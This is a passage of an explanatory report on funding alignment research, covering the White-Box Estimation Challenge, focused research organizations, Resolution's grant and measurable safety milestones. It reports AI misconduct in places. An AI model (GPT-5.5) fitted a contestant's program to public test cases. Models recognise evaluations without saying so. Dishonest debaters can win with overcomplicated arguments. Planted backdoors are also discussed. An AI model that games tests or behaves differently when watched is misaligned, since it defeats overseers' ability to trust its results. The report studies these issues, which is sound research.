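The obvious method is to run the network on random inputs and average the outputs. A layer needs 256² multiplications and about as many additions, so one pass through 8 layers takes about 2 × 256² × 8 ≈ 1.05 million operations. The warm-up budget of 6.8 × 10¹⁰ operations allows about 65,000 samples. The later budgets in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) allow about the same number.

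| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Operations allowed | Main prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | none |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

With N samples, the expected squared error is σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of a neuron's output across inputs. AIcrowd estimates σ² at about 0.18 for the last layer, so 65,000 samples give a squared error of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, or a typical error of about 0.0017. Halving the typical error takes four times as many samples, and so four times the compute.

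Using less of the budget doesn't improve plain sampling's score either, at least down to the 10% minimum. Halving the number of samples doubles the squared error and halves the share of the budget used, so the score stays the same. To beat plain sampling, a contestant has to choose better samples, use less of the budget on each one, or do without samples.

### Predicting the average without running the network

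In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate a random network's expected output without sampling. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center with money from Britain's Alignment Project, so a government grant helped produce this prize's problem.

In the first layer the calculation is exact. Before ReLU, a neuron's sum is a weighted sum of normal numbers, so it is itself normal. Its mean is 0 and its variance is the sum of the squared weights, which is about 2. The average after ReLU is then σ/√(2π), or about 0.56. If the sum has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average after ReLU is

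μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below a given value.

From the second layer on, the inputs are no longer normal, because ReLU has replaced negative values with zero. But each neuron adds up 256 of them, and a sum of many weakly related numbers is usually close to normal. The simplest version of the method treats the sum as exactly normal and tracks the means and covariances, which measure how much two neurons' outputs rise and fall together. If the outputs of one layer have means m and covariances C, the sums in the next have means Wm and covariances WCWᵀ. To a first approximation, ReLU then multiplies the covariance of two neurons by each neuron's probability of being positive, so the covariance falls to a quarter if each is positive half the time. The program repeats these steps until it reaches the last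 layer.

This takes about two multiplications of 256 × 256 matrices per layer, as much work as running 512 samples. AIcrowd gives the method's squared error as about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, about a tenth of the 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ that 512 samples would give. However, a contestant who samples can use the rest of the compute budget to run more samples and reduce the error to 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, while this version of the calculation gains nothing from extra compute.

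Wu and colleagues use the remaining compute to correct the assumption that the sums are normal. They track higher cumulants, numbers that measure how a distribution departs from the normal shape. The third cumulants measure skew, and there is one for every group of three neurons. That makes nearly 17 million at width 256, so the program stores them in compressed form. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best version needs less compute than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers only small target errors and polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, but their experiments with ReLU gave similar results. At width 256, they beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two layers and 10–100 with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

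### Why depth causes trouble

AIcrowd's *problem setup* explains that neurons are nearly independent in a shallow network but become more correlated as depth grows. A sum of strongly correlated numbers may be far from normal. Each layer's estimate also relies on the previous layer's, which is slightly wrong. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an entrant's survey of published methods, reports that errors in the means pass from layer to layer at almost full size, so they add up. The gain from the Center's third-order method fell from 46-fold with 4 layers to 1.3-fold with 32.

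Wu and colleagues conjecture that a method that tracks cumulants up to order K has a squared error, relative to the variance, of at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of layers and n is the width. If they are right, going from 8 layers to 32 at the same width could multiply the error by 16 when the method stops at covariances and by 64 when it also tracks third cumulants.

Sampling doesn't have this difficulty, and it even gets more accurate with depth, because deep random networks give similar outputs for different inputs. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an update of the survey, cites a variance of only about 0.04 at 32 layers.

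The same entrant compared a basic sampling-free method with sampling at equal compute, in a reply to the forum post *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*. The table gives the sampling-free method's squared error divided by sampling's, so a number below 1 means the sampling-free method had the lower error.

| Layers | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
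| 8 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

Phase 1 used a width of 256 and 32 layers. With that shape, the two methods are about equal before either has used most of its budget. Sampling can make better use of the remaining budget, so the shape favoured sampling.

### What the entrants built

The leading programs in the warm-up appear to have been variants of the Center's third-order method, with small learned networks added to correct its estimates. In Phase 1, which had four times as many layers, AIcrowd reports that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. The Center had strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. Phase 1 doesn't disprove that, since somebody may still find a better algorithm that doesn't sample, but it is evidence against the non-sampling methods people have now.

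These results come from public leaderboards, which don't decide the prizes. To award the prizes, AIcrowd re-runs each team's chosen programs on new networks, and it was still doing this for Phase 1 after Phase 2 had opened.

jamesrahenry counted 311 entrants in Phase 1. The most successful published entries replaced random inputs with a fixed set of directions. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so a formula can handle the input's length and only its direction needs sampling. Four teams built the same set of 66,048 directions, made up of 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. Any two groups are spread as evenly as possible relative to each other. One entrant proved that, in an idealised version of the problem with infinitely wide networks, no other fixed set of that size could reduce the expected error by more than about 0.02%, unless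 it gave some directions negative weight. Teams also saved compute by skipping neurons that were always zero on a trial batch of inputs.

Team Puffi's best entry of this kind scored about seven times better than plain sampling. The team also tried to improve the Center's approach, but *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* reports that its sampling-free entry scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, about 2.5 times worse than plain sampling. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, trained a network to do the calculation and scored about three times worse than plain sampling. The design's central component used 61% of the compute but made almost no difference to the answers.

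Nobody outside the organisers could explain the top scores on the Phase 1 leaderboard. Two entries scored hundreds and thousands of times better than plain sampling, and the organisers removed them in August. The entry that replaced them in first place scored about 35 times better, but its author had not published the method by then.

For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, partly to help methods like the Center's, and the change worked. Even the Center's example program, which tracks only means and covariances, scored about three times better than plain sampling while using 2.4% of the budget. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a sampling-free entry that scored about 200 times better than sampling and stood tenth in September. 504aldo compressed the third cumulants much further and estimated part of the fourth from the covariances, using one fitted number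 per layer. Adding the fourth-cumulant estimate halved the error with almost no extra computation, but 504aldo doesn't know why the fourth cumulants and the covariances are related in this way. The leader at the time scored about twice as well using an undisclosed method.

The Center moved the problem to a setting where its favoured approach works, so Phase 2 can't show that the approach is better in general. The change still makes sense if the Center wants people to improve that approach, and 504aldo's entry suggests that they have.

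The Center also offered a prize for ideas, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say it will choose the winners at its own discretion. It prefers methods that reason about the network's weights, and is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or code that nobody can follow. The part of the contest that matters most to the research therefore still depends on human judgement.

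This prize gives people a reason to explain their work, while the prizes for the best scores encourage them to keep it secret. One Phase 1 entrant counted 864 submissions that beat his own, nearly all without a published explanation. After 504aldo released the full code five weeks before the Phase 2 deadline, another contestant noticed 13 identical submissions under other people's names. But a third contestant improved the program by about 3.5% by changing one line, and said so on the forum.

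Contestants relied heavily on language models, which the Center encouraged. Claude wrote all of 504aldo's code, while 504aldo chose the directions to explore and checked the measurements. Another contestant, who wrote an 82-page Phase 1 report, said he had not touched a line of code in his editor during the contest. He also suspected that so many teams arrived at similar designs because they used similar models. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence that the designs are good.

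### Cheating the operation counter

A fixed budget is fair only if AIcrowd counts every operation, and its counting software, flopscope, has been one of the contest's weak points. When the Center announced the contest, it warned that a program could alter the counts held in memory. It made contestants responsible for checking that their entries, including any code a language model wrote, did not cheat.

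In Phase 1, programs could also do arithmetic outside flopscope, and AIcrowd counted the time it took against them. Phase 2 banned this. Its rules forbid contestants from using their own compiled code, running several threads at once, or calculating anything while flopscope is running another operation. Automatic checks flag suspicious entries, AI agents may examine them further, and a person reviews whatever remains unclear.

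Bugs in the counter can be just as useful to a contestant. An entrant called mliston found that, for one unusual kind of matrix operation, flopscope charged for the multiplications but not the additions, which effectively nearly doubled the budget. He told the organisers and declared his best score invalid.

Other entrants may have fitted their programs to the 50 networks behind the public scores. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, an entrant pointed to a submission that used exactly the same number of operations on every hidden network but varying numbers on the public ones. Another team learned only from a second model's check that GPT-5.5 had fitted its program to public test cases. Re-running the entries on new networks is a good defence against this. It wouldn't correct errors in how flopscope counts operations, so AIcrowd also planned to repair flopscope and re-score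 the affected entries first.

Even savings in compute that the rules allow can make the score a worse proxy. AIcrowd permits Strassen's algorithm, published in 1969, which multiplies matrices in blocks and uses seven block multiplications where the usual method needs eight. With this and other engineering, 504aldo improved the score by 31% while leaving the estimates almost unchanged. This does save compute, but the Center learns nothing about neural networks from it.

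### From a good score back to the safety question

A win on the private re-run would show that a program beats its rivals on random networks of one width and depth. A winning program that samples would be a better estimator, but it would not bring the Center closer to judging a system without running it. If the winner doesn't sample, the next question is whether it works at other depths. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any sampling-free method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit. Repeated failure would also be useful, because it would give the Center a reason to abandon its bet early.

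Moving to trained networks is a much bigger step, because training adjusts the weights together to produce particular outputs, so a program can't rely on their small effects averaging out. A method designed for random weights would probably miss a planted backdoor like those in IARPA's TrojAI programme. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and this worked slightly less well than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse once the weights stop being random, and that future methods may need a record of the training to tell learned structure from leftover randomness. Language models also have far more weights than these perceptrons and a more complicated design. Until somebody makes progress on this step, even an excellent score gives no better grounds for judging a system that people will deploy.

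An error that is small for an average can be far too large for the probability of a rare event. 504aldo's typical error in Phase 2 was about 0.00015, which is tiny for an average output but about 150 times the size of a one-in-a-million probability. Wu and colleagues therefore tested rare events separately, estimating how often a neuron's value in a random four-layer network would exceed a threshold. With compute equal to 5,695 samples, their estimates were within about 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000. Sampling with the same compute would almost always have found no cases. This is the best evidence that the approach could one day help with safety, though again only for random networks.

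Finally, someone has to supply the distribution of situations and the rule for recognising a catastrophe. Both are simple in the contest, where the inputs are random noise and the output is a number. Nobody can write a formula for everything a deployed model will encounter, so its inputs would have to be described through examples, and Wu and colleagues list handling such inputs as a major unsolved problem. The rule may be even harder to write. In an example from the Center's earlier contest on eliciting latent knowledge, a rule based on camera images would count a well-hidden theft as safe, so even an accurate program would estimate the probability of the wrong event.

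## Can focused research organizations do what programmes and prizes cannot?

More than 300 people entered the first prize round of the White-Box Estimation Challenge, and most of them kept their methods to themselves. Having many people work separately is a reasonable way to attack a problem that one good idea might solve. It works badly when a solution has many parts that have to fit together, because nobody wins a prize for building just one of them. A funder can instead hire one team to build all the parts, which is the idea behind the focused research organization (FRO).

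### Ten parts or ten guesses

Rodriques and Marblestone (2020), in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, proposed that the US government start 16 focused research organizations in four years, at a cost of about $1 billion. They argued that universities and companies leave a gap. Universities reward individual credit, so it is risky for a young scientist to spend five years on one component of a large machine. Companies are good at teamwork but have little reason to build something everybody can use for free. Wu (2023), in *Focused Research Organizations*, compares the neglected projects to smaller versions of the Human Genome Project. A country may pay for one or two projects as large as the Human Genome Project in a generation, but there are plenty of medium-sized ones.

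How much a single team helps depends on how the parts of the problem are related. Suppose a new kind of microscope needs ten components, each built by a separate laboratory with a 90% chance of delivering one that works with the rest. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a single team could raise each component's chance to 98% by moving engineers to whichever one is in trouble, the microscope would have about an 82% chance of working.

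Now suppose there are ten rival ideas for the microscope, each with a 10% chance of working, and only one needs to work. There is a 65% chance that at least one will. Putting the ten inventors in one building does little to improve those odds, and may worsen them if they talk each other into the same idea.

FROs are meant for the first kind of problem. In the 2020 proposal, a chief executive runs each one with full-time core staff, whereas a DARPA manager coordinates teams that belong to other institutions and often have other work. Each FRO would get $25–75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant. Its end point would be fixed in advance, as either a numerical target or a concrete design goal. When it closed, it would release or license its inventions, and a new company or a permanent facility might take over whatever needed maintaining.

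Rodriques and Marblestone would allow a renewal only if the extra years promised to do as much good as the original grant. This rule could matter more than the milestones. ARPA-E's directors could end projects at any time but did so in fewer than 6% of cases. An FRO closes unless someone makes the case for keeping it open, so the funder doesn't have to decide to shut it down.

### E11 Bio, Lean and a short record

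Wu reports that by mid-2023 Convergent Research had raised $50 million in philanthropic commitments for two new FROs, doubling its portfolio, and that all its FROs worked in the life sciences.

E11 Bio, a team organised like a company, aims to make maps of brain wiring a hundred times cheaper. This takes chemistry, microscopy and software, and an advance in one is of limited use until the others catch up. The team has developed a way of labelling neurons with combinations of proteins, which act as barcodes and help software recognise separate pieces of the same cell. An outsider could check the cost target, provided that it also specified how accurate the maps must be, since the team could otherwise meet it with maps full of mistakes.

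The Lean FRO works on Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical proofs that a computer checks. Making the software faster and its error messages clearer helps everyone who uses Lean, but such work rarely earns a professor tenure. Lean has become very popular for writing these proofs. It is hard to say how much of that success to credit to the FRO, because Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research years before the FRO existed, and volunteers built most of its mathematical library. An FRO's fixed term also suits Lean poorly, since a programming language needs maintenance for as long as people use it.

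It is too early to judge the model by what finished FROs leave behind, because Convergent has existed only since 2021 and a five-to-seven-year term that began then would end between 2026 and 2028. Some FROs will probably need longer than planned, because Convergent's founders found that teams could not forecast their milestones years ahead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) already credits FROs with showing that such teams can create the basic infrastructure for whole new fields. But the Federation is not a neutral judge, since it published the original proposal and later worked with Convergent to collect ideas for more FROs. There are also too few FROs to compare them with similar projects, as Goldstein and colleagues did for ARPA-E's start-ups.

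### The National Science Foundation's X-Labs

More evidence should come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which asked for advice on a programme called Tech Labs in December 2025 and launched it as X-Labs in May 2026. The programme has $1.5 billion to spend over ten years on independent, full-time teams, which NSF will pay as they reach milestones. Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, interviewed Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs. Russell is the veteran of several ARPAs who wrote that nobody really knows what makes an ARPA work.

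Teams begin with Phase 0, a planning stage with nine months of funding worth up to $1.5 million, according to R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. NSF then decides which teams continue. Those teams can receive up to $50 million a year, according to ExecutiveGov, and NSF expects them to have substantial control over their own staff, money and partnerships.

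In December 2026 NSF announced the first seven teams it intends to fund, all of them building scientific instruments. Convergent Research leads one, Theia Labs, which hopes to map individual protein and sugar molecules inside tissue, and MIT leads another. Phase 0 will cost at most $10.5 million across the seven teams, so NSF has so far paid for plans and doesn't yet know whether the labs work.

A budget of $1.5 billion would pay for only six labs for five years at $50 million a year each. The American Institute of Physics traces the idea partly to Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. He had proposed giving 25 labs $10–50 million a year each for seven years, and even the cheapest version would cost $1.75 billion.

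X-Labs also differ from FROs in what they are supposed to produce. NSF wants them to go beyond publications and datasets and develop technology that private investors will take over. An FRO exists to make things that investors won't pay for, and a dataset may be its entire product. A method for detecting deception in AI models might be very useful but still be a poor project for an X-Lab, because nobody could build a business on it.

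None of the five topics NSF has chosen is alignment. The closest in name is "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems", which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. In September 2026, NSF asked for suggestions for further topics, so alignment researchers could propose one.

### Resolution's bets

The nearest thing to an FRO in alignment is Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026. It was called Sequent for its first two weeks.

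Geoffrey Irving had been chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Earlier, at OpenAI and DeepMind, he helped establish training on human feedback, now the main way of aligning chatbots. Two of his co-founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. The other four came from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. They include Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028, many of them in Berkeley.

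The founders think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years. They accept that AI companies' present methods might work on it, but say nobody has a good reason to expect this, because all the evidence comes from weaker systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Irving recalled that his team at DeepMind had trained a chatbot called Sparrow, fairly successfully, to avoid racist remarks when it answered factual questions. When they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

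Resolution wants reasons to believe that good behaviour will carry over to new situations. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method, given enough time and data, reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions about training, then make real training fit those assumptions as closely as it can.

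It is trying several ways to get there, all of which could fail, and hopes that a few will succeed. One is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't check unaided. In a version called debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a lie. Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI with human debaters, who argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several flaws in the rules before reaching one she couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could win by making an argument so complicated that the honest debater suspected a mistake but couldn't find it, and then asking why nobody could point to the mistake if there was one.

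AI developers who trained models by debate might therefore reward convincing nonsense, and Irving thinks other kinds of oversight could have the same problem. Experiments on current models can't settle the matter, because the models' accuracy drops sharply after a few exchanges, while a superintelligent debater could presumably stay accurate for longer. Irving proposes to model such debaters mathematically and work out which rules would make honesty the winning strategy.

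A second bet is learning theory, Timaeus's speciality, which might show when during training a developer can best influence a model's behaviour. A third is the study of personas, groups of traits that go together in a model. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also began to praise dictators. Understanding these connections well enough might make it possible to preserve good traits as a model grows more capable. Resolution is also interested in estimating the probability of rare events, the subject of the White-Box Estimation Challenge.

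The most abstract project came later, when Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he and four other established researchers were joining to develop new theory about minds, including what concepts are and when one agent should trust another. One of the four, Scott Garrabrant, won first place in the first AI Alignment Prize.

### Why one large organization?

Resolution describes its plan both as a set of separate guesses and as a machine with many parts, and the case for a single organization depends on the second description. If the plan were six independent guesses, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 47%, whether or not the researchers worked in the same organization. A single organization does better only if partial success in one field can make up for what is missing in another.

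The founders give some plausible examples. A developer may be able to use learning theory to work out when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight might help with that. A game theorist may prove that honesty is the best strategy in a debate, but the proof is useless if ordinary training never reaches that strategy, and whether it does is a question for learning theory. The founders add that separate groups comparing notes every six months will do so only about six times if superintelligence is three years away.

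Their main evidence is the work that AISI's alignment team and Timaeus did together before they merged. This work suggests that the ideas fit together, but it is weaker evidence that the two groups needed to merge, because they did it as separate organizations.

The practical reasons are more convincing. Resolution is betting heavily on automated research, which takes engineers and a great deal of computing power. AI companies may also refuse to share their strongest models with outsiders who can't protect them, and securing one organization well is less expensive than securing six. The founders could have gained access to an AI company's models by joining it, but they preferred to stay outside, partly because they may find that alignment is harder than the companies hope and want to be free to say so loudly.

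### What $160 million is supposed to buy

In July 2026 Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reported the largest AI safety grant ever made by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The grant is about 200 times what all the alignment prizes have paid out. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the philanthropy committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, so one new organization has received nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to the whole field two years earlier. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation.

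| | FRO (2020 proposal) | X-Lab | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $25–75 million in total | up to $50 million a year | $108 million, plus $52 million on conditions |
| Length | five to seven years | several years | no end announced |
| Product | one tool, dataset or method | technology ready for investors | theory and experiments in several fields |
| Grounds for more money | exceptional results | milestones | hiring and need for computing |

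Resolution has a full-time team like an FRO's and a bigger budget, but it lacks the single product and fixed end date that make an FRO easy to judge. If it employed 60 people and spent $600,000 a year on each, including computing, the $108 million would last three years. It hopes to raise a good deal more after that.

The other $52 million depends on Resolution hiring successfully and needing more computing power. These conditions protect Coefficient from handing over money that Resolution can't use, but Resolution could meet both without learning anything about alignment. If the grant agreement also contains research milestones, neither side has published them. At its launch, Resolution said it would prepare to raise at least ten times its initial target if it could demonstrate "successful exploration of many parallel research investigations", a criterion that measures activity more than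 results.

Irving would like Resolution to identify an obstacle, such as the overcomplicated arguments in Barnes's debates, and show by a proof or a small experiment that one training method overcomes it and another doesn't. AI companies could then try the better method on their own systems. Failing that, Resolution would present evidence that alignment is hard, which might persuade companies or governments to slow down.

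Both would be real progress by the standard set out at the start, since one makes misaligned behaviour less likely and the other improves people's judgement of the risk. But Resolution succeeds whether a method works in a simple setting or fails and reveals an obstacle, which is awkward for a funder. Coefficient needs some way to tell an important obstacle from an idea that just didn't work.

One test of a focused research organization is whether anyone outside it changes what they do because of its work. That would be hard to fake, but good work could fail it. Irving thinks the companies neglect theory because experiments have served them so well, so they might ignore a correct warning. They might also reject a sound method because it made training several times slower.

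Coefficient could test its bets better by asking each research director, before the next large payment, to write down what they would expect to see in two years if their approach were failing. This is quite easy for debate. An independent team could argue the dishonest side on problems with known answers, with no limit on the length of its arguments, and count how often the honest side lost. HACMS tested its helicopter in a similar way.

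For agent foundations it may be impossible. Gillen writes that his team's work, like most AI safety work in his opinion, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely come in two or three years. A funder can sensibly hedge by backing some work that would be useful only if Irving is wrong, but it would then learn almost nothing from a review in 2028 about whether that part of the money was well spent. Coefficient would have to rely on other theorists' opinions, as an ordinary grant-maker does.

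### The case for small groups

In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Timaeus totalling $1,557,000, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025). The cost of Resolution would cover about a hundred such pairs of grants. The experiments on TopCoder, the programming platform, suggested that extra contestants help most when nobody knows how to start on a problem, and theoretical alignment is that sort of problem. Separate groups are also less likely to share a blind spot.

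Resolution agrees that small teams have advantages, such as strong-minded leaders, distinct cultures and little time lost to coordination. It therefore plans to give a handful of research directors, all reporting to Irving, a lot of freedom over what their teams study and whom they hire. This is a sensible compromise, but the more freedom the directors have, the more Resolution becomes several small groups that merely share an office, and the less it gains from having brought them together.

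The strongest reply is that a hundred good groups may not exist. Coefficient says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own work is limited mainly by staff time. A hundred small grants would take far more of that time than one big one. Yet the proposals that the Corrigibility Research Fund received in 2026 totalled less than 2% of Resolution's grant, and the fund rejected most of them. Many may have been weak, but it seems unlikely that the best of the rejected ones were worse value than the last few million of Resolution's grant.

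Resolution will give a small part of its money to outside researchers. This could help, because its staff can judge theoretical work better than most grant-makers can. But the applicants will include its competitors, and a small group that thinks Resolution has the wrong approach may hesitate to apply.

The field is also shorter of experienced researchers than of money. Resolution acknowledges that too few of them are available to lead new teams, and that it may make the shortage worse by hiring them. This is likely to hurt AISI. Irving says the institute finds it much easier to recruit talented juniors than senior people, and that the juniors would benefit from more experienced advice. He left his post as AISI's chief scientist for family reasons, so the institute might have lost him anyway, but Resolution did hire others from his team.

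Whether this harms the field depends on where the recruits come from. Alignment gained a senior researcher when Murfet left pure mathematics, but a researcher's move from a small alignment nonprofit to Resolution helps the field only if that person does better work there. Coefficient has also tried to increase the supply of researchers, with an initial $10 million for an institute that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety.

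The effect on younger researchers is more worrying. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need much mentoring, and it admits that this could reduce their opportunities. Gillen's team intends to take on interns and junior researchers later. Concentrating senior researchers without training anyone may be right if the field has only a few years left to solve the problem, but if it has twenty, this will leave too few successors.

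### What an alignment FRO could build

A project that fitted the original FRO model would be less ambitious than Resolution and much easier to judge. One candidate is a public library of language models with known faults, which researchers could use to test their detectors. IARPA's TrojAI programme left such a library, but it contains few large language models, and those are far smaller than the ones companies deploy. A full-time team could produce new models every few months, with faults subtler than giving a fixed reply to a fixed phrase.

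Building a library of models with planted faults is mostly engineering. Many people would use the library, but no company has much reason to give one away. A contest could use it but would be a poor way to build it, and a university laboratory would struggle to keep it up to date. The funder could check how many models the team had delivered, whether each fault survived ordinary safety training, and whether outside researchers used the models. The team would still have to decide which faults to plant, and it could easily spend its whole term on faults that real models never develop.

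## Which alignment problems have milestones that can be measured?

A team that builds models with planted faults can at least show its funder that the faults are there. Most alignment problems don't produce results that are so easy to verify, and a funder has to work out which ones are ready for a programme, a prize or an FRO. The cases so far suggest five tests for a proposed milestone.

1. Can someone specify it before anybody knows a solution?
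2. Is checking a solution much cheaper than finding one?
3. Does the score still track the goal when people optimize for it?
4. Does the score measure more than general capability?
5. Does the result carry over to stronger models, including ones that may know somebody is testing them?

Netflix could specify its target in advance and check entries easily, but it had little use for the winning system. The last two tests matter more in AI than in most fields. If a score rises whenever companies build bigger models, a funder who pays for a higher score is paying for an increase that would have happened anyway. A funder who pays for good behaviour during evaluations may get a model that behaves well only during evaluations.

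### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether well-known safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule) measured anything besides general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This sum, which they called the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models.

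They next ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two lists with Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places on the two lists. If four models come in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8, or 80%. Identical orders give 100% and opposite orders give −100%. For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

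| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | usefulness for studying oversight of hard tasks | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | resisting prompts written to get round a model's rules | −31.4% |
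| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful acts in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could raise its score on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, which they call safetywashing. Benchmarks that correlate negatively with capability are better targets, because more capable models do worse on them by default. But the easiest way to do well on one of these, WMDP, is to build a model with very little knowledge, so a sponsor would also have to require that the model stay useful.

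A small change in the scoring rule can greatly change what a milestone measures. IARPA judged its forecasters by the Brier score, and AI researchers have used the same score to test how well models estimate their chances of being right. Across language models, the score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. It is the sum of two parts, one of which shrinks as a model gets more answers right. The other measures calibration, which is whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and its correlation with accuracy was only 20.1%. A sponsor who wanted better calibration should therefore reward improvement in that part alone, though it is also easy to game. A model that reported its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find its mistakes.

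A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety, because random scores would also have one. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks with the same stated purpose agreed with one another. Capability benchmarks of the same kind usually ranked the models in similar orders. Benchmarks of refusal, social bias and the detection of unsafe content often didn't, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders.

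Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring method predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. Benchmarks that used an AI model as judge tended to agree with each other whatever their subject. BBQ, a popular test of bias, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

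Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since "bias" may cover several different things. Either way, a sponsor's choice of benchmark could decide who wins the prize.

Some scores have cruder faults. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and labels each as safe or unsafe. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge, π is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.69. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that this was higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

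The same team at first thought it had found a trade-off between recognising harmless records in R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks in another benchmark. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models, but +0.02 when the sample grew to 18. Mistakes like this are probably common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

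### Models that recognise a test

All these scores rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of test conversations from records of real use. Their AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

The ability to spot tests is awkward to measure. The real conversations came from two companies' models, and which model had written a conversation explained 11% of the variation in the answers. Every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as especially realistic. A careless choice of conversations could therefore change which model seems best at spotting tests.

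Recognising a test when asked also differs from noticing one unprompted. AI companies usually look for the latter by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method is unreliable, citing AISI's results for two Claude models. When AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. A funder who had chosen fewer such remarks as a milestone would have paid out even though the newer model was better at recognising tests.

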